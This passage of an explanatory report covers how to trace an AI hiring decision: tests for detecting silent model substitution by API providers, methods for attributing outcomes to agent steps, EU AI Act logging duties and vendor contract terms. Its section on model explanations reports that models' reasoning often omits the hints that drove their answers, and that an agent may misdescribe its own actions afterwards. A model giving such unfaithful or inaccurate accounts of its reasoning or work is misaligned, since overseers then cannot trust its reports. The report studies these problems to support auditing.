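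Customers can test for such changes statistically. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect two sets of replies to the same prompts, one from the API and one from a trusted reference, and count how often the texts match position by position. If replies resemble others in their own set much more than those in the other set, the two sets probably come from different models. In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning that it typically detected a real alteration about three times in four. The researchers then audited 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a cost of at most a dollar each, and found that 11 gave replies that didn't match those from the weights Meta had released.

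Meta publishes its Llama weights, so researchers can run an authentic copy as a reference. For a closed model such as Claude, a customer has to use earlier replies from the same API instead. That works only if somebody collected them before the dispute started.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) also relies on an authentic copy of the model, but needs only one API reply to each prompt. The test ranks that reply among many from the local copy, typically 100 according to *DiFR* (2025). If the API runs the same model, its reply is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. If its replies keep landing at one end, the API is probably serving something else.

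Chauvin and colleagues detect model changes by using the near ties that cause trouble for replay. They look for very short prompts for which the model's first token varies between runs at temperature 0. A small change to the model is enough to break such a tie, and the first token then stops varying. They sampled each prompt 50 times as a baseline, and each later check needed only 15 one-token replies. They monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in 8, including the Mistral redirect.

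Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year at that price level. But the researchers chose cheap endpoints, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models. In a later and larger search, they failed to find a suitable prompt on 22% of endpoints. On two, the provider hid the model's reasoning, so they couldn't see the first token. Hidden reasoning may well rule out the method for the kind of model a screening firm would use today. The method also reacts to almost any change, so a firm could use it to learn that something happened on 29 January but not whether the cause was new weights or a new system prompt.

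A model sold cheaply by a reseller may not match the official version. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, test for this by asking for obscure numerical facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. Near that edge, a model often gives the same answer each time, even a wrong one, while other models give different answers. In laboratory trials the method caught all 155 substitutions that would have made commercial sense, with no false alarms in 16 trials on genuine models. On six reselling platforms it flagged 7 of 28 endpoints, and six of the seven were advertised as Claude. Two of the seven were close to the threshold, and Fang and colleagues stress that a flag shows a mismatch but not its cause.

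The researchers also tried older tests on genuine models running under different instructions and temperatures. The test from Gao and colleagues raised a false alarm in 29 of 30 trials. It was designed for comparisons with identical settings, so this result is less damning than it sounds. A software firm can keep its own prompts and temperature fixed between March and October, but not the settings that the model provider controls and doesn't publish.

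Substitution is hardest to detect when a company sends only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measures how surprising each reply would be if the advertised model had written it. The test first corrects for anything that shifts all the replies together, such as a different temperature, and then counts the replies that still stand out. When a tenth of 200 requests went to a substitute, it had at least a 69% chance of raising an alarm in 13 of 16 settings. When the researchers adjusted two older tests, one by Gao and colleagues and one by Zhu and colleagues, to tolerate the same legitimate variation, neither detected anything in the comparable short-reply trials.

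*API-TAIL* has a serious weakness in detecting version changes. It raised an alarm at most 7% of the time on long replies when tested against the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform. A customer who suspects an unannounced version change would be looking for this kind of difference.

| Test | What it compares the API with | Size of one check | Usable on closed models? |
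|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Authentic copy, or the same API earlier | About 10 replies to each of 20–25 prompts | Yes, with earlier replies |
| Zhu and colleagues | Authentic copy | 1 reply per prompt, against typically 100 local ones | No |
| Chauvin and colleagues | The same API earlier | 3 replies to each of 5 prompts | Yes, if the first token is visible |
| Fang and colleagues | Official API | 105–681 questions | Yes |
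| *API-TAIL* | Authentic copy | 200–400 replies | No |

All five tests describe an endpoint's general behaviour, and none can show which model answered the clerk. If a firm had run daily checks, it could say that the model's behaviour seemed stable in the week of the rejection. But if a fault was affecting 16% of requests that week, the firm still couldn't tell whether the clerk's request was one of them. To find out, it would need the model provider's record of where the request went.

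### Attributing the result to a step

For the missing page, attribution is fairly easy once the parsed text is available. It is harder when an agent takes several steps, each partly random and each able to influence the next. Mahale uses a constructed example, a chain simple enough to work out by hand, to show how attribution can go wrong with the natural approach of rerunning each step and blaming the one that changes the final result most.

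The chain has four steps. The first three each produce 0 or 1 with equal probability, but of these, only the second, a retrieval, affects the result. The fourth step, a tool call, copies the retrieval's value 90% of the time and otherwise reverses it. The result is the average of the retrieval and the tool call. In the run under investigation, the four steps produced 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the result was 1.

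Suppose an investigator reruns the retrieval many times and lets the tool call run again each time. The retrieval gives 0 in half of the runs, and the average result falls from 1 to 0.5. The retrieval's measured effect is −0.5, which seems right for the step that mattered most.

The investigator now reruns the first step, which has no connection with the result. All the later steps also run afresh, including the retrieval, which again gives 0 half of the time. The average again falls to 0.5, so the first step also gets an effect of −0.5, even though the retrieval caused the drop. Mahale proves that the two figures are equal on every run of this chain, so more reruns would not separate them.

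To keep chance from changing the later steps, the investigator reruns one step and gives every later step the random numbers it used originally. This technique is called common random numbers. Suppose the retrieval originally gave 1 by chance and the tool call copied it. When the investigator changes the first step, the retrieval still gives 1, the tool call still copies it, and the result stays at 1.

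| Step | Effect with new random numbers afterwards | Effect with the original random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| First step (irrelevant) | −0.50 | 0 |
| Retrieval (decisive) | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Third step (irrelevant) | −0.05 | 0 |
| Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With the original random numbers, both irrelevant steps get exactly zero, but a step that feeds into the result can also get zero. In about one run in ten, the tool call reverses the retrieval, so if the retrieval gives 1, the tool call gives 0, and vice versa. The average is 0.5 either way. The retrieval's measured effect is therefore zero, because the two routes by which it feeds into the result cancel out. If the investigator holds the tool call at its original value and reruns only the retrieval, the average result moves by 0.25.

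This kind of exact zero occurs only when the two routes have equal weight, and in Mahale's trials it disappeared at every other weighting. Partial cancellation can still mislead. If the retrieval counted for 60% of the result and the tool call for 40%, the measured effect on those reversed runs would be 0.1, while the direct effect would be 0.3.

A step's measured effect can also be zero because the step isn't random. If it always does the same thing with the same input, rerunning it changes nothing, however important it is. Mahale treats such a zero as a missing measurement. If the clerk's parser dropped page two every time, an investigator could rerun it a thousand times on the same PDF and its measured effect on the score would still be zero. To expose the fault, the investigator has to replace the parser's output with the correct text, which means knowing or guessing what that text should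 be.

Even sound measurements can point to different steps. Mahale compared the method with an earlier rule by Shah, which selects the last step that still had a measurable effect. Shah's rule selected the tool call in all 60 runs, while the measure with the original random numbers selected the retrieval in 52. Mahale regards both answers as defensible, since the difference came from the retrieval but the outcome became settled at the tool call. If two companies ran those two steps, each could commission a competent analysis and use it to blame the other.

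The better measure is also hard to apply to a real language model. The software chooses a token by drawing a random number and checking which token's share of the probability it falls in. A changed prompt moves the boundaries between those shares, so the same random number may select a different token. Mahale's simulations compared two probability distributions that differed by a fixed moderate amount. Reusing the random number gave the same token up to 63% of the time with a vocabulary of 32 tokens, but as little as 0.4% of the time with 100,000. A more careful method kept agreement at 82% across vocabulary sizes, but it needs the model's full set of probabilities at each draw. The software firm would have to get those probabilities and the original random numbers from the model provider.

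Nobody knows how often such cancellations or false ties occur in working agents. Mahale designed an experiment to compare the steps that ordinary monitoring tools highlight with those that caused the outcome, but had no live system to run it on and published only the plan. The chain shows that a step with a measured effect of zero may still have contributed to the outcome, but it doesn't give an error rate for a real hiring tool. The discussion of proposals for joining up records covers what companies would have to store for this kind of analysis.

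### What a model's own explanation is worth

Reading what the model wrote before answering is easier than tracing causes from outside, and it sometimes helps. In the clerk's case, a remark about two years of payroll work would have helped.

A model's written reasoning can leave out the real cause of its answer. Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option (A). The models became more likely to choose (A), and their reasoning justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. Anthropic researchers ran a similar test on newer models in 2025. They added hints to questions and looked at the cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39%.

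Those percentages come from particular models and hints, so an employer can't use them to judge how far to trust a current model's reasoning about a CV. Outsiders also can't repeat the test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet through Anthropic's API, because that model has been retired. The results do justify treating a model's reasoning as a lead to check against other records. For instance, reasoning that never mentions a candidate's age is only weak evidence that age played no part.

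The model provider can examine the model's calculations, but the results may depend on how it analyzes them. Mahale cites a companion study of claims about which internal parts of a model produced an output. In that study, 73.2% of pairs of analyses reached different conclusions, even though the choices behind each analysis were defensible. If the provider sent the clerk's lawyer one such analysis, the lawyer would have only one of several possible answers.

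Asking the model afterwards is an even weaker way to reconstruct the decision. When a recruiter types "Why did you reject this candidate?", the software sends a new request, and the model writes a new reply from the text in that request. It has no private memory of the calculation in March. If the firm still has the encrypted reasoning and sends it back, the model may be able to use it, but the reply is still an account of that reasoning written afterwards.

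Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, make a related point about agents that write software. Companies built their review procedures around human programmers, who can answer questions about a change later. Once an agent's session ends, there is no colleague to ask, and running the same request again may produce different steps. Kainan and Hershman, who work for the software company JFrog, want companies to rely on session logs that record each prompt, tool call and result in order. Such a log could show that an agent deleted a file at 14:02. If the agent says the next day that it only moved the file, the log of that conversation is evidence only of what the agent said, and a reviewer would need the session log to check whether it was true.

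A later explanation could make things worse for the clerk. A model given the same text, without page two, will probably report the same lack of payroll experience in convincing detail. The recruiter would then have two statements that appear to support each other, though both are based on the same incomplete CV.

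## What the EU AI Act requires each party to keep

The software firm deleted its log of the clerk's request after 90 days, which the EU AI Act does not yet forbid. From 2 December 2027, companies that supply or use AI for recruitment in the EU will have to keep such logs for at least six months. If the firm deleted the log as soon as the law allowed, the clerk would still have no answer in month 7. The firm might also comply with a log that never contained the parsed CV, because the Act specifies very little about what a log must record.

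### The duties in order

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the current text of the Act with the changes of July 2026 marked. Five provisions deal with the logs and documentation of high-risk systems.

| Article | Who must act | What they must do | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | System provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically | The system's lifetime |
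| 19 | System provider | Keep the logs under its control | At least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control | At least six months |
| 21 | System provider | Give an authority documentation, and access to the logs under its control | On a reasoned request |
| 18 | System provider | Keep the technical documentation and related papers | Ten years from the system's release |

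Article 12 requires the system to be designed to log events relevant to three purposes. The first is identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a *substantial modification*, meaning a change that the system provider didn't plan for when it first checked the system against the Act, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The second is monitoring the system after its release, and the third is letting the deployer monitor it in use.

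Taken literally, Article 12 requires only that the system be able to log, not that anyone switch the logging on. Relying on that reading would be unwise, because a software firm that shipped its tool with logging off would have trouble explaining to a regulator how anyone was monitoring it.

Articles 19 and 26(6) require logs to be kept for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months. For recruitment, the appropriate period could well be longer, since a rejected applicant may take months to learn that software was involved. The Act doesn't name a longer period, and other EU or national law can set a different one. The Act specifically mentions data protection law, which generally allows a company to keep personal data only as long as it needs them. A cautious firm could therefore have reasons both to keep logs longer and to delete them sooner. Banks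 and other financial institutions keep their logs with the records that financial services law already requires of them.

Article 21 lets a national authority that gives reasons ask the software firm for access to its logs, but it doesn't give the clerk that right. A firm based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU who can answer the authority's request.

The companies involved may also have different regulators. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, puts the Commission's AI Office in charge of supervising most systems made by the same company or group as the model they run on. An ordinary employer that uses such a system stays under its national authority. If a model company sold the finished screening tool, the AI Office could ask for the seller's logs while a national regulator dealt with the employer.

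The documentation that Article 18 preserves for ten years describes the system in general. It must explain how the software components feed into one another and list relevant changes over the system's life. An investigator might learn from it that the firm rewrote its parser in May, but not what the old parser did to one CV in March. Mahale points out that the description of the system is kept twenty times as long as the record of its operation.

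### What "under their control" leaves out

Articles 19 and 26(6) apply only "to the extent such logs are under their control", and Article 21 repeats the condition, but the Act doesn't define control.

Some such condition makes sense, because a software firm may sell a tool that the employer installs on its own servers. The firm may then never see the logs, and can't reasonably be required to keep them. But it is hard to say how far control extends when one company stores a log and another can access it.

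On a narrow reading, a company controls only the logs on systems it runs. The employer in the clerk's case would then have to keep whatever reached its own applicant database, and the software firm the rest. On a wider reading, a company also controls logs it can obtain from someone else, through a download button or a contractual right. The employer would then have to export the tool's log before the software firm deleted it.

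Article 13 gives the wider reading some support. The instructions that come with a high-risk system must describe, where relevant, any mechanism that lets deployers collect, store and interpret the logs. An employer whose manual explains how to export the logs would find it hard to argue that it couldn't get them. No court has ruled on the question, since the duties don't apply yet.

Neither reading places much obligation on the model provider. In the clerk's case, the model provider neither provides nor deploys the recruitment system, so Articles 19 and 26(6) don't bind it. The software firm doesn't run the model provider's servers and generally can't retrieve the copies kept there for abuse monitoring. All three companies could comply fully even if the record of what happened inside the model provider's service was deleted after 30 days or never existed. As Mahale puts it, no single party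 need hold the whole trace. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) finds the same problem in systems made up of several agents, where each agent may have its own log but no log covers the complete decision.

For the clerk's application, the duties would be roughly as follows once they apply. The judgements in the middle column are interpretations of the text, and a regulator could disagree.

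| Record | Clear duty to keep it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the request and score returned | Probably, for the software firm | Nobody could monitor the tool without them |
| Model name requested | Probably, for the software firm | A change of model could be a substantial modification |
| Parsed CV text | Unclear | Depends on what the firm designs its log to record |
| System prompt and retrieved passages | Unclear | The documentation may describe the prompt without showing which version ran |
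| Recruiter's batch rejection | Unclear | The tool logs it only if the recruiter worked in the tool |
| Original PDF | Not under these articles | An uploaded file is not an automatically generated log |
| Exact model version and server that answered | No | Only the model provider has it |
| Verdict of the model provider's filter | No | Only the model provider has it |
| Readable hidden reasoning | No | Only the model provider has it |
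| An outside service's record of an agent's query | No | The service is neither system provider nor deployer |

The parsed text is the record that would show that the page was missing. Whether the software firm has to keep it depends on a design choice the firm makes.

The gap on the model provider's side closes in one arrangement, when the model company sells the finished recruitment tool. The company is then also the system provider and runs the model on its own servers, so Article 19 could extend to logs that show which model version produced an answer and what the filters did. The gap remains for an employer that builds its own tool on another company's API, because the employer can't see what happens on that company's servers.

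### How an employer can become the system provider

In three situations, Article 25(1) moves the system provider's duties to a deployer, distributor, importer or any other third party.

The simplest way for the employer to become the system provider is to put its own name on the software firm's screening tool and offer it to its subsidiaries. A contract may still allocate the duties differently.

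The employer also becomes the system provider if it makes a substantial modification and the tool remains high-risk. Lowering the pass mark from 60 to 50 on a settings page is unlikely to count, because the software firm planned for customers to make that change. Replacing the tool's scoring step might count as a substantial modification if the employer trained the new model on its own past hires.

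The last situation is a change of purpose. A recruiter who starts scoring CVs with a general chatbot may turn a system that wasn't high-risk into one that is. The employer then takes on the obligations of a company that builds recruitment software, even though it has never seen the chatbot's code. It must have automatic logging that meets Article 12, keep technical documentation for ten years and be able to answer the regulator's questions.

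In each case the original provider stops being the provider of that system under the Act. It generally has to help the new provider, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The employer in the chatbot example could therefore take on a provider's full set of duties with perhaps only a chat history to meet them. The control condition would limit the duty to keep logs to those the employer can obtain, but the employer would still need a system that logs properly under Article 12. The employer should probably stop using the chatbot for CVs.

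### What the model provider owes the software firm

Article 53, which has applied since August 2025, requires the model provider to write technical documentation about the model, keep it up to date, and provide it to the AI Office and national authorities on request. The provider must also give information to companies that intend to build the model into their systems. This information must give them a good understanding of what the model can and can't do, and enable them to meet their own obligations under the Act.

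The second half of that sentence is the best argument for a right to records of individual calls. The argument would be that the software firm must keep logs, so the model provider must supply whatever the firm needs to keep them, including a record of which model version scored the clerk.

The argument is weak for two reasons. First, Article 53 requires the model provider to draw up information and keep it current, which suits a manual better than a record of a past event. The minimum contents, listed in an annex to the Act, include items such as the formats the model accepts and the maximum size of its input. Second, Article 19 only requires the software firm to keep logs under its control, so the firm can comply without the model provider's records.

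Article 53 would help the clerk's lawyer more modestly. If the documentation gave a maximum input length, the lawyer could check whether a two-page CV came close to it and, if it didn't, rule out one explanation for the missing page. Model providers must also cooperate with the Commission and national authorities, which might bring out a record of a call if one still existed, but this duty doesn't require them to keep anything in case regulators ask. Anything more would have to come from the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires between the software firm and its suppliers.

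A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights is exempt from both documentation duties, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. The software firm may therefore receive less documentation. But if it runs the model on its own servers, it controls the logs that a closed model provider would have held, and Article 19 applies to those logs.

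### What a log has to contain

The Act sets minimum log contents for only one use, remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people at a distance by comparing their faces or other features with a database. These logs must record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. Mahale observes that the Act sets no minimum for credit scoring, which it also lists as high-risk. The Act also sets no minimum for recruitment.

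Scholars disagree about how much Article 12's general wording requires. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which proposes how to investigate AI incidents, interprets Article 12 as requiring enough traceability to reconstruct how the system functioned. It adds that the Act doesn't define a way to prove which model version was running. Mahale reads Article 12 more narrowly because its three purposes all concern the system as a whole. A provider could therefore log enough to serve those purposes and still be unable to identify the step that determined a contested decision.

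Mahale's reading is closer to the text, which requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" and does not mention reconstructing a decision. The Act's explanatory preamble does little to clarify this. Recital 71, which *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) quotes in its guidance on record-keeping, describes documentation in some detail, from algorithms to testing, but has only one sentence on logs.

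A regulator could still argue from the three purposes that a recruitment log must at least let somebody compare the submitted CV with what the model received. If the parser drops the second page of every long CV, experienced applicants will systematically lose out. That looks like the kind of risk that Article 12 logs are meant to reveal, and a log of scores and times wouldn't reveal it. The argument is much harder to make for a parser that failed once, on one PDF, than for a fault that recurs.

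*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) accepts that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty, but bases its argument on Article 14, which requires that people be able to understand a high-risk system's output and override it. A record that lacks the information needed to settle a dispute can't prove that anybody was in a position to exercise that oversight. The clerk's log might read "score 42, rejected" with a time beside it, which would be accurate but wouldn't help the employer show that its recruiter had any chance of noticing the mistake. The employer may therefore want a fuller log for its own defence, whatever Article 12 requires.

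### A standard that refers back to the Act

EU product laws often leave technical detail to *harmonised standards*, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains the procedure for AI. After the standards bodies publish a standard, the Commission checks it against the Act. If the standard passes, the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal, and regulators then presume that a company following it meets the requirements it covers. A software firm might reasonably expect such a standard to specify what to put in a log.

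Mahale found that the Act leaves the details of logging to a technical standard, while the Commission's request for that standard refers its drafters back to the Act. The Commission adopted the current standardisation request, M/613, in June 2025 and addressed it to the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Its instructions on logging are 32 words long. They call for specifications that "comprehensively cover all elements referred to in Article 12" but don't name any item that a log should contain.

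The drafters can still fill the gap, and they have started to. CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), the draft European standard on logging for AI systems, has sections on events that point to hazards, may indicate a substantial modification, support monitoring after release, or help the deployer. It defines traceability for the purposes of Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, in enough detail to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

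The log could pass this test and still be of no use to the clerk. If the software firm released the tool with the faulty parser, the tool was working exactly like the version on the market when it lost page two.

Other parts of CEN's draft are more promising. An event can include an expected change that fails to occur, and the examples of events include changes in the quality or integrity of data. A parser that receives two pages and passes on one would fit both descriptions fairly well. The draft also counts interference with fundamental rights as harm, and requires the system provider to consider whether any harm it has identified would be irreversible. If so, the provider must keep logs until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it, which could take much longer than six months. A lost job opportunity looks irreversible once the employer has hired somebody else. But the provider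 makes that assessment, and may see a rejected application as reversible because the applicant can apply elsewhere.

*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) suggests that a logging standard could be more specific, prescribing fields for inputs, outputs, the model's identity and version, its data sources and any tool calls. The input and model identity fields would give the clerk's lawyer the parsed text and the name of the model.

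The draft is also late. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to have the main AI Act standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. Public comment on the logging draft ran from 28 May to 20 August 2026, and publication is forecast for 30 May 2027, three months after the Commission's request for the standard expires on 28 February. If the forecast holds, the Commission will have about six months to review the standard before the recruitment rules apply. Companies that want to prepare can buy the draft from the German standards body, DIN (2026), at prices starting at €90.50.

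The European draft relies on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, which is also unfinished. According to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), the international standard supplies the technical foundation and the European one connects it to the Act. National standards bodies had until 10 February 2026 to vote on the international draft (ISO/IEC, 2025). It had reached the final-draft stage by June, and StandICT.eu's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence*, still listed it at that stage in September. The entry describes common requirements for logging and an information model, which is a shared structure for log entries. This could make it easier to match the software firm's log with another company's, if both keep logs.

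The Act has one harmonised standard, EN 18286. The Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal on 19 October 2026, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reported. The standard covers quality management, the internal procedures a company uses to meet its obligations, so it doesn't specify what a log must contain. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, the European Ombudsman, the EU's complaints watchdog, pressed the Commission for more openness about how these standards are developed.

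### The case for leaving it open

The Act's loose wording has merits, because a single list of log fields would not suit every high-risk system. The high-risk category includes CV screening, credit scoring, border control and safety components in regulated products. A useful log for a machine's safety component might consist mostly of sensor readings, while one for a CV tool consists mostly of text.

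A list of what to log can also become outdated. The Act dates from June 2024, before customers of the large model providers were routinely receiving encrypted reasoning that they couldn't read, and a list from that month would probably have left it out. Detailed logs also create more copies of an applicant's CV that could leak. CEN's draft takes the same approach as the Act. The system provider sets the level of traceability based on the system's purpose and the hazards it has identified, and more serious hazards bring extra requirements. Mahale criticises the Act only for leaving the level of detail to the system provider, and doesn't claim that it prevents good logs.

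These are good reasons not to write one long list for every system, but weaker reasons to have no list for recruitment. The biometric minimum has four items and doesn't depend on any particular technology. A recruitment version could be just as short: the time, the model and version requested, the input as the model received it, and the person who acted on the result. The privacy objection applies mainly to the input, and the firm could address it by setting a fixed deletion date. At present, a detailed log would often embarrass the company that decides how much to log.

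### When the duties begin

The log duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The European Union said it postponed the duties because standards and guidance were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

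The delay covers Articles 12, 18, 19, 21 and 26, but some provisions that depend on records have applied since August 2026. Mahale names an affected person's right to an explanation under Article 86 and the system provider's duty under Article 73 to investigate serious incidents. For about sixteen months, a company may have to explain a decision or investigate an incident even though the Act did not require it to keep the log it would need.

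If a firm lawfully puts the first unit of a tool on the market before the rules begin to apply, it can generally keep supplying the same type and model afterwards without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A screening firm might therefore release its tool in November 2027 and try to avoid changing the design.

That would be difficult with a rented model, because the firm would have to switch to another when the provider retired it. The amending regulation's preamble doesn't specify whether replacing the model counts as a significant change in design, though it seems to be one when the software's scores come almost entirely from the model.

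### Four years in California

California already has a longer and more specific rule for hiring. The state Civil Rights Council's employment regulations, in force since 1 October 2025, require employers to keep automated-decision system data for four years from the date of the record or the employment decision, whichever is later. The term covers the system's inputs and outputs, including data about individual applicants, as well as data used to customise the system for a particular employer.

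The rule applies to employers with five or more employees and to other covered entities, such as employment agencies. A company that screens applicants on an employer's behalf can count as the employer's agent, and the regulations treat an agent as an employer. A firm that sells screening software might therefore have to keep records too, depending on how much of the screening it does. A model provider that only answers API requests is much less likely to count as an agent.

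California's rule is limited too, since it covers only records that the employer or other covered entity created or received. An employer that received only a score and a summary might not have to obtain the parsed text from its software supplier. But if the supplier counted as an agent, the rule would cover the supplier's copy, and the clerk's lawyer could still ask for it in month 7.

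## How contracts divide records and responsibility

Where the Act leaves a record to the companies' discretion, their contracts determine whether anyone keeps it and who can ask for it. In the clerk's case, the employer has a contract with the software firm, and the software firm has one with the model provider, usually standard terms it accepted online. The employer has no contract with the model provider, so it has to ask the software firm to obtain any records the model provider holds.

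### The standard terms

OpenAI and Anthropic each spread their business terms over several documents. The main ones are OpenAI's Services Agreement, in its May 2025 version, and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to online terms, quotes the same wording on ownership, service changes and damages from an OpenAI version dated 1 January 2026, and had recorded no change to that version by late October. Each company also has a data processing addendum that covers personal data. OpenAI (2025) updated its addendum in December 2025, and Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) took effect in February 2025. Large customers may negotiate different terms.

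| Clause | OpenAI | Anthropic | Effect on the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Belong to the customer | Belong to the customer | Ownership brings no general right to a copy |
| Checking outputs | Customer's job | Customer's job | Only the customer can prove that anyone checked |
| Audits | Once a year, to check the personal data terms | Usually once a year, for the same purpose | May show whether the provider deletes data on time, but not how it handled one CV |
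| Help with investigations | Personal data breaches and data protection duties | The same, with notice of a breach within 48 hours | A wrong score is not a breach |
| Changes to the service | Email notice if an update materially reduces functionality | Notice of changes to the terms, but no clause on changes to models | Scores can shift without any notice on file |
| Claims the provider will cover | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | The provider has no duty to defend a customer over a rejected applicant |
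| Liability cap | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Losing a customer's evidence costs the provider little |
| End of the contract | Deletes content within 30 days, with exceptions | Deletes data within 30 days, with exceptions | Leaving the provider starts a countdown |

The help with investigations covers only breaches, which both companies define as security failures that lead to the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data. If an intruder had deleted page two of the clerk's CV from Anthropic's servers, Anthropic would have to notify the software firm and cooperate with its investigation. If a fault had sent the clerk's request to the wrong model, the same clause probably wouldn't apply, because security wouldn't have failed.

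OpenAI's clause on changes has a similar gap. A customer notified of a material reduction in functionality has five business days to decide whether to end the contract. But an update that makes a model better overall and slightly harsher on payroll clerks doesn't obviously reduce functionality. OpenAI does warrant that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. If the documentation promised that a dated model name always meant the same model, replacing that model without notice could breach the contract, though the customer would still have to prove the replacement.

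Duties to share information fall mostly on the customer. Anthropic's commercial terms require customers to cooperate with its reasonable requests for information about how they use the service, so that it can enforce its usage policy. The terms don't oblige Anthropic to tell a customer which model version handled a past request.

### A right to deletion but not to preservation

Anthropic's terms treat a customer's inputs and outputs as the customer's confidential information, which Anthropic must destroy promptly on request unless the law requires it to keep them or they are in automatic backups. No clause lets the customer require Anthropic to preserve them. If the software firm heard about the clerk's complaint on day 20, when Anthropic might still have its copy, the firm would need Anthropic's agreement to have that copy kept.

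OpenAI's contracts used to include a limited duty to preserve evidence. The November 2023 *Business Terms* required either party, if it wanted the other to cover a legal claim, to cooperate in investigating the claim, "including preserving and sharing the applicable Customer Content". The 2025 agreement still requires cooperation but omits those words. The old duty applied only when one party was defending the other, so it would not have helped an employer with an internal complaint.

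Customers have the clearest right to a copy when they leave. If the customer asks within 30 days of the contract's end, Anthropic must return the data it still holds or provide a way to download it. The addendum defines this as data submitted through the service, which would include the parsed CV but perhaps not the score. OpenAI will return or delete personal data as the customer instructs. A software firm could therefore get the parsed CV by cancelling its contract, provided the ordinary retention period hadn't already run out, but few firms would shut down their own product for one applicant.

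While the contract is running, data protection law offers a better route. Both providers promise some help to a customer that has to respond when the clerk asks for a copy of their personal data. Anthropic promises "reasonable and timely assistance", while OpenAI promises technical and organisational measures as far as possible. Neither promise requires the provider to have kept any records.

The record of an ordinary request can be deleted from the provider's systems in 30 days, before a dispute about it can go to arbitration. Anthropic's terms give the two companies 45 days to settle a disagreement informally before either can start arbitration, and OpenAI's give them 60. Anthropic's terms do let both sides seek equitable relief, which includes court orders to do or stop doing something, so a software firm could ask a court to order the record preserved. The firm would have to act within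 days, and would need a lawyer who knew that the record existed.

### Who pays for a claim

An *indemnity* is a promise to cover another party's losses from a legal claim. OpenAI and Anthropic both indemnify business customers against certain intellectual property claims, such as an allegation that the model copied somebody's text. Neither indemnity would cover the clerk's claim that the screening was unfair.

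OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) withdraw the indemnity for outputs in several situations, including when the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features, or when the output was combined with another company's product. A customer that expects a copyright claim therefore has a financial reason to record its settings and keep the original output, but it has no comparable financial reason to keep them for the clerk.

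OpenAI's customers make a broader promise in return. They must indemnify OpenAI against claims related to their applications, including the screening tool, or their content. Suppose the software firm paid OpenAI $20,000 last year, and the clerk sued OpenAI and won $150,000. The firm might have to cover the full $150,000 plus legal costs, because the liability cap doesn't apply to indemnities. If OpenAI had instead caused the firm a loss by breaking the contract, the firm could normally recover at most $20,000, and nothing for lost profits. Anthropic's customers must also cover, without a cap, claims related to their inputs or to uses that break its policy, except to the extent that Anthropic's own breach or violation of law caused the claim.

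The indemnity can help the software firm get evidence, however, because whoever covers a claim controls the defence, and the company it is protecting must cooperate. If the clerk sued OpenAI, the software firm would be paying for OpenAI's defence and could demand its reasonable cooperation in investigating the claim, which might include records of the request. OpenAI would have no such duty if the clerk sued only the software firm.

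These clauses bind only the companies that agreed to them. They don't limit what the clerk can claim.

### Do the usage rules allow CV screening?

Anthropic and OpenAI both allow their models to be used in hiring, with conditions. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists screening, ranking and rejecting candidates as high-risk uses. A qualified person with the authority to change the model's recommendation must meaningfully review it before anyone acts on it. Applicants must also be told that AI was involved, but not necessarily which company's model was used. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit automating high-stakes actions in areas such as employment without human review.

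The clerk's recruiter rejected everyone below 60 in a single batch, which would be hard to call a meaningful review of the clerk's score. A full log would help the clerk, but it could also prove that the software firm's customer broke the model provider's rules. The firm may be answerable for that breach, so it has an incentive not to keep such a log. A firm with a careful customer has an incentive to keep one, since a record that a recruiter opened the CV and changed the score would be good evidence of compliance.

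The date of the decision also matters because Anthropic's policy has changed. According to ConductAtlas, the current version took effect on 12 November 2026. Anthropic said in an earlier update that its high-risk requirements covered consumer-facing uses, not dealings between businesses. It is debatable whether those requirements covered a screening tool sold to employers. A company that may have to prove compliance later should save a dated copy of the policy with its logs.

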